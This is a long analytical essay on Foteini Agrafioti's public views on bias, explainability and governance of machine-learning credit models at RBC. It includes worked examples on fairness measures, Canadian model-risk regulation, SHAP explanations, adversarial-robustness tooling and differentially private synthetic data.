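# Foteini Agrafioti's public views on trust and AI governance in banking

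## Who Agrafioti is and how a bank checks its models

Foteini Agrafioti is an engineer who joined Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), the country's biggest bank, in 2016 as chief science officer and co-founded its AI research institute. Since then she has repeatedly said in public that a bank depends on trust, so it cannot try out machine learning on its customers the way a technology company might. In machine learning, a computer fits a model to past examples instead of following rules written by a person, as older software did. Banks were checking statistical models for errors well before she joined RBC, and knowing how they did so makes her statements easier to judge.

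### From heartbeats to a bank

Agrafioti came from Greece to the University of Toronto for a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, according to her speaker's biography at TEDMED, a medical conference. There she invented HeartID, which identifies people by their electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity. The trace differs enough between people that software can compare a new one with a stored one and decide whether both came from the same person. In 2011 she founded a company, Nymi, to sell the idea as a wristband, and she was its chief technology officer. She then ran research and innovation at a firm called Architech, according to *Foteini Agrafioti*, a profile from Canada's Top 40 Under 40. A heartbeat login relies on an estimate, so it can let in an impostor or lock out the owner. A lender can make the same two kinds of error, by approving a borrower who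 won't repay or rejecting one who would.

Her current title appears to be Senior Vice President, Data and AI, and Chief Science Officer. That title comes from an undated biography by RBC Borealis, as the institute has been called since it merged with the bank's data teams. Constellation Research's *Foteini Agrafioti*, also undated, lists her as "Senior Vice President of RBC Borealis". Some of the RBC biography is out of date, because it still lists her as co-chair of a federal council that she had left by March 2025. The bank also put its AI scientists and engineers under another executive in February 2026, according to RBC's *Bruce Ross* (2026), and it is unclear whether her title changed as a result.

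The Government of Canada launched the council, called the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, on 14 May 2019, with Agrafioti and the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs (Government of Canada, 2019). Its members were to advise on economic growth from AI and on keeping the technology in line with Canadian values. One of their first projects was a working group on making money from Canadian-owned AI. Agrafioti's government role therefore involved both promoting AI and being cautious about it from the start, much as her job at the bank did.

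Her time as co-chair probably ended with the council's first long term. *Meeting summaries* from ISED, the federal industry department, show that a senior official thanked members on 24 November 2023 for their work over the term, and they list no other meeting until June 2025. On 6 March 2025, the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) introduced a refreshed council with Diane Gutiw and Olivier Blais as co-chairs. The new National Council on AI, whose launch Nichols (2026) reported in October in *Federal government launches new national AI council*, has 13 members, including Bengio but not Agrafioti.

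In *RBC's chief science officer on AI, bias and explainability*, an interview on Rotman Insights Hub, Agrafioti acknowledged that it was unusual for a bank to own an institute like hers, then called Borealis AI. The interview first ran in the Winter 2020 issue of Rotman Management, the University of Toronto business school's magazine. She said banks already use data every day to make decisions, such as when they estimate risk or look for fraud, so better statistical methods were a natural investment. RBC also wanted to work out what banking would become, own intellectual property that would keep it competitive, and keep talent in Canada. She had watched the country's computer scientists invent important methods and then leave for the United States, and an employer of RBC's size had an interest in giving them a reason to stay. At the time of the interview, the institute had about a hundred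 employees, mostly scientists with master's degrees or doctorates.

Those aims conflict a little. A firm that wants an edge has reason to keep its best methods private, while researchers of the kind she hoped to retain expect to publish. Agrafioti said the institute did both, and she presented its papers as a contribution to the wider field. The papers do contribute to the field, but an outsider who reads one about a method learns little about how any particular model treats RBC's customers.

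### What a credit model does

Customers applying for a loan have the most at stake. A credit model uses statistics or machine learning to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Its inputs typically are income, existing debts, the share of available credit already used, the length of the credit history and missed payments. Its output is a probability or a score that represents one.

In the classic version, logistic regression, the developer fits a weight for each input from past loans. The weighted inputs add up to a score z, and a formula turns the score into a probability of repayment:

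p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an applicant with z = 3, the formula gives p = 0.953. If a recent missed payment takes one point off the score, p falls to 0.881. Suppose the bank earns $600 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on one that isn't repaid (these figures are invented). The bank can then expect a profit of about $334 without the missed payment and a loss of about $68 with it. The break-even point is p = 0.893, so a bank that looked only at profit would approve the loan in the first case and refuse it in the second. An error of a few percentage points in p can reverse either decision, which is why banks put so much work into checking the estimate.

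Machine learning replaces the single weighted sum with a more flexible model, such as several hundred decision trees or a neural network. This model can pick up how factors combine. For example, a high card balance may matter a great deal for someone with a short credit history and hardly at all for someone with a long one. However, nobody can read the reasons for a refusal from a list of weights.

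RBC (2026) announced in August that it had built its retail credit underwriting on ATOM, its own foundation model (a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks). In October RBC added that machine learning had let it offer roughly 40 per cent more credit limit increases to clients with under two years of credit history than conventional methods would allow. Both announcements are press releases, and neither includes the repayment record of the clients who got the extra credit, which a validator would want to see first.

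### One model through validation

In model validation, people who did not build a model check it before it is used and at intervals afterwards. Practice differs between banks, but a credit model usually goes through steps like the following.

**Data review.** The validator checks where the past loans came from, whether the records are accurate and whether the people in them resemble future applicants. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its data hold no outcomes for applicants it turned away. Machine learning makes this review harder because it uses more inputs, and messier ones. It can also combine several inputs that look harmless individually into a proxy, a variable that stands in for a protected trait, as a postal code can for ethnicity. In 2019, Agrafioti took up the question of what old lending data carry forward.

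**Testing on unseen cases.** The developer holds back some loans and the validator scores them. One test measures ranking, or how often the model gives a borrower who repaid a higher score than one who did not. A result of 50% is no better than chance. The other test measures calibration, meaning that among applicants with p near 0.95, about 95 in 100 should have repaid. A model can rank well and still be poorly calibrated, and in the example above calibration decides who gets the loan. It also helps to test on later years than the developer used, since the model will be used in economic conditions its training data doesn't cover. Flexible models make all these tests less reliable because they can memorise quirks of the training loans. A developer who tries two hundred versions and keeps whichever does best on the held-back loans has in effect trained on them, so the validator needs a fresh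 set.

A validator also compares the model with a simpler one, such as logistic regression. If the simpler model does nearly as well, there is little reason to use an opaque one. Average accuracy is a poor guide here, so it is better to examine the applicants on whom the two models disagree. Suppose the simple model gave the applicant with the missed payment 0.881, a refusal, and the complex model gives 0.92, an approval. Someone has to find out why. A person can explain the simple model's score by arithmetic, using its weights. For a model with several hundred trees, the usual approach is to change one input at a time and watch the output. This only approximates the reason, and it can mislead when inputs move together, as income and debt do.

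**Independent approval.** A person or committee with the authority to reject the model reads the validator's findings and decides whether to approve it. Machine learning makes independence harder to maintain, though it affects the procedure less. A bank that gathers its specialists in one institute, as RBC did, must still find reviewers who can understand the model but aren't on the team that built it.

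After a model launches, staff monitor it by comparing its predictions with what borrowers do. It can take a year or more to learn that a loan is bad, so in the meantime staff check the inputs for drift, which is when applicants gradually stop resembling those in the training data. A model that updates itself is harder to monitor because the version in use may no longer be the one the committee approved.

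The bank eventually retires a model and replaces it, keeping the old one for a while as a fallback. Withdrawing a shared foundation model could cause trouble because it would disrupt every model built on it.

### What OSFI asks of banks

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which oversees Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers, already supervises much of this. It has had a guideline on model risk for deposit-taking institutions since 2017. OSFI released the replacement, *Guideline E-23*, on 11 September 2025 (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *Client Advisory*). The new guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, so the 2017 text still applies to RBC.

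The new guideline applies to every federally regulated financial institution and to every kind of model, including AI. OSFI defines a model as anything with an input component, a processing component that finds relationships between inputs, and a result that staff can use, which would include many spreadsheets. Industry respondents asked for something narrower, but OSFI's Amar Munipalle replied in the covering letter to *Guideline E-23* that the breadth was intentional. Risk ratings keep it workable. Each institution rates its models on factors such as the size of the portfolio and the model's complexity, autonomy and effect on customers. The rating determines how often reviewers look at a model, how much paperwork it needs and how senior the approver must be. Institutions can skip most of the process for models with negligible risk.

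OSFI also requires a model's review to be independent of its development, though the model's owner may be its developer or its user. Approvers may pass a model with known weaknesses if safeguards compensate for them, or if the people responsible justify using it anyway. The institution keeps a record of each model that carries real risk, listing its data sources, approved uses, limitations, dependencies and next review date. Model governance, in the wider sense, is the set of rules, roles and records that determine who may build, approve, use, change and retire a model.

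OSFI adds considerations for AI at most steps rather than creating a separate regime. Model owners should decide early how explainable a model needs to be, meaning how well people can say why it produced a particular output. They should also consider other controls if the model is a black box, and ask whether it could lead to biased outcomes. Reviewers then check whether the explanations are good enough for the intended use. OSFI lets each institution define when a self-learning model has changed enough to count as modified. It makes no exception for black-box models from outside vendors. Respondents asked for a grace period to validate vendors' updates after deployment, and OSFI declined, though a bank may allow limited uses before validation is complete.

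OSFI's *Backgrounder* describes all this as principles-based and notes that it prohibits no modelling approach, which leaves a lot to the banks. The guideline sets no minimum accuracy and requires no fairness measure (a number that compares how a model treats different groups, such as approval rates among people who would repay). It does not list the comparison with a simpler model among the things a reviewer may do. OSFI ties unfair outputs from biased data to reputational risk, which is a danger to the bank. This makes sense for a supervisor whose main concern is sound institutions, but it gives little direct help to applicants who want to know why they were turned down. Agrafioti's position on lending, that a bank must understand exactly why the algorithm decided as it did, is stricter than anything in E-23.

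### The public record

She has explained that position at length in only a few places. Besides the Rotman interview, there is RBC's *AI for Good*, in which John Stackhouse, an RBC executive, interviews her for the bank's website. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news outlet, has an author page, *Foteini Agrafioti*, for opinion pieces under her name. Most of her other statements are a sentence or two in press releases, which communications staff usually help write. She does not appear in either of the 2026 releases on credit. In August RBC quoted Chris Phillips, from technology, and Gopala Narayanan, from risk management. In October it quoted the chief executive, Dave McKay, along with Ross and the head of technology and operations. RBC's newest claims about lending by machine learning therefore have to be attributed to the bank and the people it quoted, and Agrafioti has to be judged on her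 own statements, most of which are earlier.

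## 2019 to early 2020: biased lending data and unexplainable models

Agrafioti gave her fullest account of bias in AI in two interviews. RBC published the first, with Stackhouse, on 22 May 2019, after editing it for length and clarity. In the second, published in Rotman Management in Winter 2020, she applied the argument to lending. Neither interviewer challenged her much, so her arguments need to be checked against other people's work.

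### Her case for caution

Agrafioti told Stackhouse not to assume that data are objective. People produce data as they live and work, so their habits and prejudices end up in it. Her example was Google's translation engine. She said older software matched texts word by word, while newer software used neural networks trained on long documents in two languages, which improved translation more than researchers expected. But the documents mentioned more male doctors and more female nurses, so the software could change a female doctor to a male one when translating from English to French, which she said nobody at Google had intended.

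In the Rotman Insights Hub interview, she made the same point about lending. Banks train credit models on historical data, some of it from a time when lenders weren't thinking about bias. If a bank can't be certain its past decisions were fair, it has to be careful with models built on them. She did not say that RBC's own lending had been biased.

She then said that almost all of the best machine learning models are unexplainable, because people can see what goes in and what comes out but not how the model got there. In her view, a bank can't extend or refuse credit based on a model it can't explain. It has to ensure "beyond a doubt" that there is no bias, which she said means making the models explainable.

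She contrasted this with many technology companies, which she said release new tools and wait to see whether there is a backlash. She did not name any. She added that her institute hired people from varied backgrounds and had staff whose job was to look for ethical problems in products.

### Facial recognition, and the biases she would keep

Agrafioti had founded a biometrics company that identified people by their heartbeats. She told Stackhouse that deep learning had made facial recognition accurate enough to cope with a new beard or haircut, but that the training data under-represented some ethnic backgrounds. In early 2018, her opinion piece for the magazine Maclean's, *Ensuring that artificial intelligence is ethical?*, gave figures from research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who had found that commercial face-analysis programs made errors on at most 0.8 per cent of light-skinned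 men and on up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

Agrafioti called San Francisco's new ban on facial recognition by city agencies an "excellent, bold move", but she didn't oppose every use of the technology. In Ontario, problem gamblers had put themselves on a list of people for casinos to turn away. When the list grew too long for guards to memorise, casinos began using facial recognition cameras. She praised the province's privacy commissioner for working out how to protect privacy in the scheme. The case may have bothered her less because the gamblers had signed up, although the cameras also had to scan everyone else at the door.

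Stackhouse asked whether countries with fewer scruples would pull ahead. Agrafioti hoped other countries had scruples too, but conceded that a developer with unlimited data and no restrictions would be many steps ahead.

When asked whether researchers could contain bias, Agrafioti said it was "very hard to solve" and that some biases are good. Her examples were drivers slowing down on wet roads and an exceptional trader whose intuitions are worth copying. She seems to be using "bias" in two senses. *Financial Risk Management and Explainable, Trustworthy, Responsible AI* (Fritz-Morgenthal, Hein and Papenbrock, 2022) separates wanted bias, which makes a risk model useful, from unfair bias. A credit model, for example, has to be biased against people who miss payments. Both of her examples are wanted bias, so they don't justify tolerating unfair bias in lending. They do show that "no bias" needs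 a definition, which she didn't give in either interview.

### How biased lending stays out of sight

Biased lending is much harder to spot than a bad translation, which anyone who reads both languages can recognize. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a bank for loans, and loan officers decide whom to approve.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 800 |
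| Good payers approved | 720 | 450 |
| Bad payers approved | 80 | 50 |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Good payers who get a loan | 90% | 56% |

The groups are equally creditworthy, yet 350 good payers in B go without a loan, against 80 in A. It is as if the officers had judged everyone alike and then randomly reversed three in every eight of B's approvals, so borrowers in both groups repay at the same rate. If the officers had held B to a higher standard instead, B's borrowers would have repaid more often than A's, and an auditor might have noticed.

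The bank can see that it approves B's applicants less often, but it can't tell whether it has good reason to. Suppose only 500 of B's applicants would have repaid, and the officers approved 90 per cent of them, the same share as in A. The bank would have the same records, with 500 loans to B, of which 450 were repaid. The two cases differ only in what the refused applicants would have done, which nobody observed.

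Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects real lenders on a large scale. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records of 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejections from LendingClub, an American online lender, so about 86 per cent of the applications have no repayment outcome. Statisticians have tried to correct for missing outcomes by inferring them. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines one attempt, at a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and concludes that the data could not support the correction. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests run only on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a credit model is for everyone who applies.

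A bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. But at the invented figures used earlier ($600 earned on a good loan and $5,000 lost on a bad one), it would lose about $108,000 on a hundred such loans in B, even though 70 of the borrowers would repay.

Now suppose the bank trains a model to imitate its officers and deletes the column that records each applicant's group. Nine in ten of B's applicants live in the east of the city, compared with one in ten of A's. If the officers ignored address when judging applicants within each group, they approved 53 per cent of applicants from the east and 77 per cent from the west. The model therefore gives eastern applicants lower scores, reproducing the officers' bias by using address as a proxy for group.

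Credit models usually learn from repayment, which is safer. In this example, eastern and western borrowers repay equally often, so the address wouldn't help such a model predict repayment. The bias returns if the bank fills the gaps in its data by counting refused applicants as defaulters, because then only 45 per cent of B looks creditworthy, compared with 72 per cent of A. It can also return through the inputs, since people who couldn't get a first loan have less credit history when they apply again. Agrafioti's warning is right, but how much it matters depends on what the model learns to predict, which she didn't discuss.

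She also told Stackhouse that Canada has an advantage because its data are diverse. Diverse data may well help with her own example, a diagnostic system trained on MRI scans. They wouldn't help this bank, where half the applicants already belong to group B and the problem is the decisions made about them.

The example strengthens her complaint about technology companies. Waiting for a backlash only works if users can see the fault. A good payer in B who is refused a loan cannot know that a similar applicant in A got one, so there may never be a backlash.

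### Why fairness measures conflict

Even a bank that knew every outcome would have to choose a fairness measure. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave an identity that explains why the choice is hard. She was studying scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. For lending, with approval as the positive decision and repayment as the positive outcome, it reads:

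FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

- p is the share of a group's applicants who would repay.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the bank approves.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of bad payers whom the bank approves.

Approved bad payers make up FPR × (1−p) of a group's applicants, and approved good payers make up TPR × p. The ratio of bad to good payers among approved borrowers is also (1−PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives the formula. For group A above, it gives 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.40, which matches the 80 of 200 bad payers approved. For group B, it gives 0.25. Because p is the same in both groups, the officers could have matched the groups on every measure, so they can't use the formula as an excuse.

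Now suppose that repayment rates differ, and 600 of B's 1,000 applicants would repay, against 800 in A. The bank can try several ways to match A's results.

| | Good payers approved | Bad payers approved | Approved borrowers who repay | Share of bad payers approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 | 80 | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| B, matched on repayment and TPR | 540 | 60 | 90% | 15% | 60% |
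| B, matched on TPR and FPR | 540 | 160 | 77% | 40% | 70% |
| B, matched on approval rate (best case) | 600 | 200 | 75% | 50% | 80% |

No row for group B matches group A in every column. At these invented figures, matching both error rates would cost the bank about $680 per loan in group B. Matching the approval rate means lending to at least 200 people who won't repay, however good the model is. A perfect model, which no lender has, would remove only the conflict between error rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that such a model would have a false positive rate of zero in every group.

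A bank usually applies one cut-off to everybody, so groups may differ in the share of good payers approved (TPR) and the share of approved borrowers who repay (PPV). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. If those are read as repayment rates, a common cut-off of 0.5 refuses 28 per cent of good payers in the first group and 53 per cent in the second. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.3 closes that gap, but by Chouldechova's identity, only about 54 per cent of that group's approved borrowers would then repay, against 73 per cent in the first.

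Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues accept that definitions of fairness partly contradict each other, and say each institution must choose between them based on its strategy and ethics. A bank that promises "no bias" without naming a measure leaves that choice open.

### Two ways to explain a credit model

An interpretable model is one that people can read directly, such as logistic regression, where they can look at the weights. A more recent kind, the explainable boosting machine, fits a curve for each input and adds the results, so an analyst can plot how the estimated risk changes with income.

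The alternative is to keep an opaque model and explain its outputs afterwards. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 0.90 chance of repaying. Adding only one applicant's missed payment lowers this to 0.86, adding only her high card balance lowers it to 0.88, and adding both lowers it to 0.74. The missed payment lowers the figure by 0.04 if added first and by 0.14 if added after the balance, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.09. The balance lowers it by 0.12 if added after the missed payment and by 0.02 if added first, so its Shapley value is −0.07. Together they account for the whole drop of 0.16.

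With d inputs, the general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|!(d−|S|−1)!/d! × [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the rest come from a background sample of other people. A model with 30 inputs has more than 500 million such sets for each input, so software usually estimates the sum. SHAP is the best-known tool for this.

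### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people making high-stakes decisions shouldn't rely on such explanations. She reasons that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere it could replace the model. An explanation that is right 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and nobody knows which one. It may also use different inputs from the model.

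She also rejects the common belief that opaque models are necessarily more accurate. She says the difference is often insignificant when the data is structured and the inputs are meaningful. Most credit files fit that description. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, and being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data helped far more. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions, possibly including credit scoring, when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

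Recent tests mostly support her on accuracy. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) used a validator's ranking test to compare three models on LendingClub loans. Logistic regression scored 66.5 per cent, the opaque XGBoost 66.9 and an explainable boosting machine 67.4. The researchers didn't tune the models extensively, and the data cover only people who got loans.

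*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports more mixed results. On Taiwanese credit card data, plain logistic regression scored about 72 per cent on the same measure, and XGBoost scored nearly 78. A hybrid that adds an opaque correction to logistic regression matched XGBoost. The simplest readable model was less accurate than XGBoost, though a better readable one might not have been.

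Others reply to Rudin that an approximate explanation can still be useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments, and people rely on them anyway. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system and its visual explanations were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than the system alone. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes experiments in two areas of public policy in which interpretable models weren't necessarily more explainable to people than black boxes.

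I doubt the medical argument carries over to refused applicants.

A bank and an applicant it has turned down may want different things from an explanation, unlike a doctor and a patient, who both want the right diagnosis. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) finds that post-hoc explanations are of very limited use in situations like the bank's, partly because the recipient can hardly contest them.

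SHAP explanations can also be unstable. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same trained models and the same people. For one refused loan, the first run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as most important, while another run ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. On a large credit dataset, with one type of neural network, two runs gave different top inputs 43 per cent of the time. On a smaller German dataset, the top input hardly ever changed. Larger background samples may help, but they require more computation. A bank that sends a customer the reasons from one run may be sending reasons that another run would not give.

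This evidence supports Agrafioti's demand that a bank know exactly why a model made a given decision, and it suggests that using an interpretable model is the surest way to meet that demand. She had already said in Maclean's that if science had no definitive solution yet, one should consider "trading accuracy for explainability". The LendingClub figures indicate that a bank may lose little accuracy by doing so.

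### From "no bias" to "explainable"

Her next step is weaker because she moved from having to rule out bias to having to make models explainable, as if explaining a model would rule out bias. Many people link the two. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that dealt with explainability also dealt with fairness.

Explanations help people find bias. If the bank in the example had a readable scorecard, an analyst would see that it deducts points for an eastern address and could ask why. But if nobody asked, the scorecard would still be biased against B, even though the bank could explain every refusal exactly.

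Shapley values have the same limit. They might show that the address lowered someone's score, but not that it was standing in for group B. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how proxies can be given the importance that would otherwise go to a protected trait, so the listed reasons look harmless. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, offer a method for finding unjustified proxies and illustrate it on German credit data. The method needs background knowledge, including which people in different groups are equally suited to a loan, and the bank in the example doesn't know this about the people it refused.

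To show that bias is absent or small, a bank needs to know who belongs to which group, choose a fairness measure and have some evidence about refused applicants. It could do all of this with an opaque model. Explainability still matters because customers deserve reasons and analysts need to find mistakes, but it can't replace those measurements.

Only months before she said "beyond a doubt", Agrafioti had told Stackhouse that bias was very hard to solve. The two statements are consistent if she meant that banks should keep machine learning out of lending until the problem is solved. That reading fits her description of bias as one of the biggest obstacles to AI in financial services. But loan officers can't meet that standard either. In the example, they approve 56 per cent of group B's good payers and 90 per cent of group A's. A model that approved 75 per cent of B's and 90 per cent of A's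 would still be biased, but it would give loans to 150 more good payers in B. A bank that insisted on certainty would have to reject that model and leave the decisions to its loan officers.

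## 2020 to 2022: public tools, private data and advice to other firms

Agrafioti mostly talked in 2019 about what a bank shouldn't do with machine learning, but by 2020 she was offering to help other companies use it properly. On 1 October 2020, Borealis AI opened RESPECT AI (Responsible, Ethical, Safe, Private, Equitable and Compliant Technology), a free website with code, tutorials, papers and lectures. In the announcement, RBC's *New survey shows that businesses want to practice more ethical AI* (2020), Agrafioti said that many companies and developers "do not have the resources to implement AI safely and ethically". She expected the site to help firms in all industries adopt AI more responsibly.

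The hub covered five areas. For robustness, a model's resistance to deliberate attempts to fool it, Borealis supplied AdverTorch, a code library with more than 1,000 downloads a month. For data privacy, it supplied papers and code for making private synthetic data. The fairness area had tutorials on bias and guidance for organizations, model governance had guidance and expert interviews, and explainability had technical articles and business blogs. Agrafioti's main worries about lending had been bias and unexplainable models, but RBC listed code only for robustness and privacy.

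RBC also said the code was for researchers and developers and was "not designed for commercial use". It came with no warranty, and a company without the resources to use AI safely would have struggled to do much with it.

The hub is still online but shows few signs of upkeep. In August 2026 its main page, RBC Borealis' *Advancing responsible AI adoption*, had the same text as in November 2024. It still quotes the 2020 survey, but it puts the wrong figure, "92%", above a sentence about companies that consider ethical AI important. In the survey, 77 per cent of AI users said that, while 92 per cent had concerns about the ethical challenges.

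As of May 2025, AdverTorch had 27 reported issues open and its code had last changed on 14 September 2023, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Its developers wrote it for Python 3.6, a version of the programming language that lost official support in 2021. RBC Borealis still lists the synthetic data toolbox too, though it is unclear whether anyone maintains it.

### Two polls of Canadian businesses

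Agrafioti based her point about resources on a poll that RBC had commissioned for the launch. In September 2020, Maru/Matchbox surveyed 622 owners and senior decision-makers at Canadian businesses, mainly small and midsized ones. In 2022, RBC Borealis published a second poll, run with Maru.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Meet barriers to ethical AI | 93% | 95% |
| Have someone responsible for AI ethics | 53% | Just over half |
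| Understanding of bias in AI | 44% don't understand the challenges | About 40% are familiar with them |
| Can fully explain their models' decisions | 23% | Not reported |
| Can recognize and fix a model's bad behaviour | Not reported | About 17% |

Cost and lack of understanding were among the main barriers both times. Little seems to have improved in between, although the questions differed and RBC Borealis gave no sample size for 2022.

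The 2020 figures are also less precise than they look. Several describe only firms that were using AI, and RBC didn't say how many firms that was. The 2022 report put AI use before the pandemic at 47 per cent, which would be about 290 of the 622 firms. Even a random sample of 290 would leave the 53 per cent figure uncertain by about six points either way, and Maru drew its respondents from business panels instead. The 23 per cent who could fully explain their models are harder still to interpret, because RBC called them simply "businesses", which could mean a share of all 622 or only of those using AI. If it meant all 622, then about half of the firms using AI could fully explain their models, which is much better than 23 per cent.

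The poll relies on what managers say about their own companies, so it can't show whether their models are fair, and a manager who claims to be able to explain a model may be mistaken. RBC also had an interest in the headline number because it was launching a product for firms that faced barriers. Most businesses would probably say that cost, time or lack of understanding gets in the way of any new technology.

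The less flattering answers from 2022 are more informative, because respondents had little reason to make themselves look bad. Only a third of AI users had dedicated IT support to lead their AI work, and fewer than one in five had ever withdrawn a model. Only about one in five businesses named ethics as a critical risk to their AI efforts, and most ranked privacy, cybersecurity and regulation higher. Many firms may not have considered AI ethics urgent, so lack of money may not be the whole problem.

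### What AdverTorch tested

AdverTorch tests whether someone can fool a model by making tiny changes to its input. In an example from its developers at RBC Borealis, a neural network recognizes a photograph of a panda, but labels it a bucket after a change too small for a person to see.

The simplest attack in the library needs one step. The software works out, for every pixel, which direction of change would increase the model's error, then moves each pixel that way by the same small amount η:

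x′ = x + η · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the original input and L is the error. Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large effect. Suppose a fraud model has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and gives a payment a score of z = 1, which means an estimated 73 per cent chance of fraud. Lowering every input by 0.2 reduces z to −1 and the estimated chance of fraud to 27 per cent.

*advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes AdverTorch, a library of attacks, defences and training methods. The main training method creates attacked examples as the model learns and trains it on those as well. Its developers mentioned fraud detection as a likely target, since criminals could profit from fooling it. But several of the defences, such as image compression and smoothing, only make sense for pictures, and the example training script used images of handwritten digits. Fraudsters also can't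 change every input, because some, such as the age of an account, come from the bank's own records. AdverTorch was useful for research on robustness, but a bank would have had to adapt it before using it to test a fraud model.

### How private synthetic data works

Artificial records could help banks by letting researchers and outside suppliers develop models without seeing real customers' files. RBC said its method let scientists use large data sets "without risking the exposure of personal identifiable information".

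Producing the records takes three steps.

1. **Train a generator on real records.** A common type, the generative adversarial network (GAN), has two parts. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by trying to fool the discriminator.
2. **Add noise during training.** The danger is that the networks memorise real customers. In one widely used method, the software calculates how each real record would change the discriminator, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. It keeps a running count of the privacy lost, and training stops when the count reaches a chosen limit.
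3. **Release artificial records.** The generator learns about customers only through the noisy discriminator, so the bank can draw as many records from it as it likes without weakening the guarantee.

*Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes a variation for credit records. The method sorts the records by credit risk, then trains a separate network for each group to compress and rebuild its records, adding noise throughout.

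The guarantee is called differential privacy. *Effective and Privacy preserving Tabular Data Synthesizing* (2021) explains it as a limit on how much the trained model can differ depending on whether any one person's data were included. Formally, a randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

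Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. The term δ (delta) allows for a tiny probability that privacy loss exceeds the limit set by ε, and the example below sets δ to zero.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 borrowers, and 1,000 of them have defaulted. It wants to publish the number of defaults without revealing whether Maria is among them. An intruder already knows whether each of the other borrowers defaulted, so the exact count would reveal whether Maria did. The lender adds random noise to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution and with an average size of 1/ε. The intruder initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Maria defaulted.

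| ε | Most the intruder's odds can change | Highest the 50% can rise | Average error, one count | Average error, each of 100 counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 55% | 5 | 500 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 148 times | 99% | 0.2 | 20 |

Protecting a single count barely reduces its accuracy. But useful synthetic data must preserve many patterns, such as defaults by age, income and region, and each one uses up part of the privacy limit. The last column shows the error if the lender divides ε equally among 100 counts. At ε = 1, an average error of 100 moves the overall default rate from 10 per cent to 9 or 11. In a group of 200 borrowers with 20 defaults, the same error makes the count useless. More advanced methods need less noise, but small groups still lose the most accuracy, which makes it harder for a bank to check whether it treats minorities fairly.

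RBC's phrase "without risking" is therefore too strong, because differential privacy limits the risk without removing it. Customers' protection depends on ε. *CTAB-GAN+* (2022) compared several generators and used ε settings of 1 and 100. At ε = 100, the intruder's odds can change by a factor as large as a 44-digit number, so there is practically no guarantee of protection, though a real attack might still fail.

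In tests, the trade-off is less consistent than the table suggests. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) tested several methods at ε = 0.2, 1 and 5. As ε rose from 0.2 to 5, loosening privacy, one method's average error on simple queries about a bank dataset fell from 0.007 to 0.003, as theory predicts. But another method, a generative network, produced loan data that was less useful for training predictive models, with its score falling from 0.46 to 0.36. The choice of method mattered at least as much as the privacy setting. At ε = 1, scores on the loan data ranged from 0.25 to 0.41.

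*Comparative Study of Differentially Private Synthetic Data Algorithms* (2019), an earlier review of a contest run by NIST, the American standards agency, gives one reason. It found that some methods introduce errors when they tidy up their results, and that those errors don't shrink as ε rises. It also found that GANs produced much less useful data than simpler methods. Borealis promoted its toolbox a year later. At least two of the toolbox's five generators appear to have been GANs, since the code for them used in *CTAB-GAN+* came from a toolbox of nearly the same name.

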